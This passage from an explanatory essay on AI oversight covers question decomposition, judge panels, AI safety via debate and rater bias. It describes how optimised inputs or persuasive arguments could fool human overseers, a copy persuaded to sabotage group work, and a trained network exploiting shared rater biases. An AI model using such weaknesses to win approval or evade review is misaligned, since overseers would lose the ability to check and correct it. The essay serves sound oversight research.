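where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of drawing $Q$. With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 1,000 draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity $k_A$. If the group can break every question into parts simpler than $k_A$, no member ever sees an attack. An attacker then has to find a question that produces a harmful part even after others have divided it up, which should be harder. Repeating the process with groups of groups should raise the difficulty again.

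The parts become simpler if each leaves out enough of the original. With 16 parts, nobody should be able to guess the original question from one part with probability above 1 in 32, so each part must drop about 5 bits of information.

Christiano also estimates how well people could test whether simple questions are safe. One person who thinks of a new question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce about two million. If they look for tricky questions, he suspects they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by drawing questions at random. He would be surprised if a search equivalent to 100 million random questions found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He would not feel safe assuming that $10^{30}$ questions contained no attack, and he doesn't know where between the two figures attacks would begin to appear.

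These figures are educated guesses, and a test that found no attacks would give a weaker guarantee than it seems to. If 100 million random questions contained no attack, we could be 95% confident that attacks make up fewer than about 3 in 100 million. A trillion questions could still contain 30,000 attacks. The protection depends on keeping an attacker from choosing which parts reach the overseers. Christiano also says that his measure of complexity isn't the right one yet.

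Dividing a question among several people can also make the answer worse. Christiano gives the example of someone who learned French by exposure and may translate a whole sentence well without being able to explain how. If each person sees only a word or two, the translation gets worse. Similarly, sixteen people who each see one patch of a photograph can't be misled by a parachute drawn across all the patches, but they may also fail to recognise a cat that fills the whole picture. A group can also do harm even if each member behaves well. For instance, it might work out what the user wants and pursue it without anyone asking whether the user would approve.

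### Eleven judges with the same weakness

Courts and medical boards often protect themselves against individual error by asking several people. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Eleven judges decide independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that at least six of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{11-k}\;\approx\;0.92.$$

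Suppose 11 judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is then right 92% of the time. If an input lowers every judge's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only 37% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 99.999% of the time on ordinary inputs and about 16% of the time on this one.

| Judges out of eleven whom the input affects | Majority is right |
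|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Three | 83% |
| Six | 67% |
| All eleven | 37% |

When the input affects six of the eleven judges, the panel is slightly less reliable than one unaffected judge. Adding judges helps only if they don't share the weakness. Christiano makes the same point with copies of himself. If a clever argument would persuade one copy to sabotage the group's work, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

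How much people's weaknesses overlap is therefore as important as how weak they are, and the evidence suggests that they overlap quite a lot. Reznik and colleagues found that people mostly agreed about ambiguous pictures that blended two classes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant on all ten political issues, and in 45 of 49 groups of participants defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. A panel that is diverse in age or politics may still share the same weaknesses.

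Judges with different information or methods are a better choice, because an argument can't persuade someone who never sees it. One judge might read the AI system's argument, another might see only the data, and a third might run a test without hearing from the system.

### Two opposed advocates

Each overseer on a panel still has to find the flaw without help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's tricks, and the hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The debaters can also narrow a long argument to one disputed step, so the judge may be able to settle a question whose full answer would take too long to read.

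"AI safety via debate" tested debate on MNIST with a neural network as the judge. The judge saw only a few pixels of a digit, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing them. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from the debate, it was right 88.9% of the time, even though one debater chose its pixels to mislead the judge.

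Debaters in this game could select evidence but couldn't invent it, because every pixel they revealed was in the image. But in an argument about policy or software, a debater can make a false claim that the judge can't check. The approach also assumes that the judge answers the final, narrow question correctly. If the judge has a weakness that either debater can exploit, and a warning from the other debater doesn't protect against it, whichever debater finds it first may win.

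Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers can study whether people judge debates well enough before AI debaters exist, because the question is about people and humans can play all the roles. The persuasion experiments don't show whether people judge debates well enough, because each participant heard from only one side. But AI lost its advantage in those experiments when its messages were as short and slow as a person's. This suggests that a strict length limit would be a sensible rule for debates, since neither side could then win by making more claims than the judge can check.

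### Quick approvals

It is reasonable to assume that an optimised input can influence people who decide in seconds. Perturbations swayed some answers in the experiments with briefly shown pictures, and Dezfouli and colleagues got people to make more mistakes in a fast task. Veerabadran and colleagues call it concerning that perturbations made by a network can alter human perception, though they did not test practical consequences.

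An effect too small to matter for one person can matter a great deal in training. Suppose raters prefer answers with some irrelevant feature 52% of the time, as people did with the most subtly altered pictures. Nobody would notice this bias in a single comparison, but over 10,000 comparisons, 52% is four standard errors from an even split. A network trained on those comparisons can therefore learn that raters favor the feature and add it to every answer. Averaging over many raters doesn't solve this problem, because it removes their random errors but not the bias they share.

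In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues advised designing systems that stay secure even though some components are not robust. For this kind of review, that advice applies to the people as well. A quick human approval can be one check among several, but a plan that fails whenever a rater is misled relies on raters more than the experiments justify.

### Careful review

The evidence that human overseers can be fooled is much weaker when they have time to look. Changes as small as those that fool networks have hardly ever made people misname a clear photograph under these conditions, and the larger changes that do work may alter what the picture shows. The perturbations known today pose little risk to a reviewer who can ask for the original image or a photograph from another angle.

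Having time to read did not stop AI arguments from changing people's opinions, but those people had no correct answer to find and gave their new rating straight after the conversation. Careful reviewers can check claims against outside sources, wait before deciding and refuse to approve what they can't follow. How much these habits help against a system optimised for approval is still unknown, but the test with faulty programs could measure it. If reviewers with a week and full access to the code approved more of the faulty programs when a more persuasive system wrote the explanations, unhurried human judgement would be exploitable in the sense that matters for safety. If their error rate stayed the same as the explanations became more persuasive, that would be good evidence for relying on careful review, at least for questions that reviewers can check.
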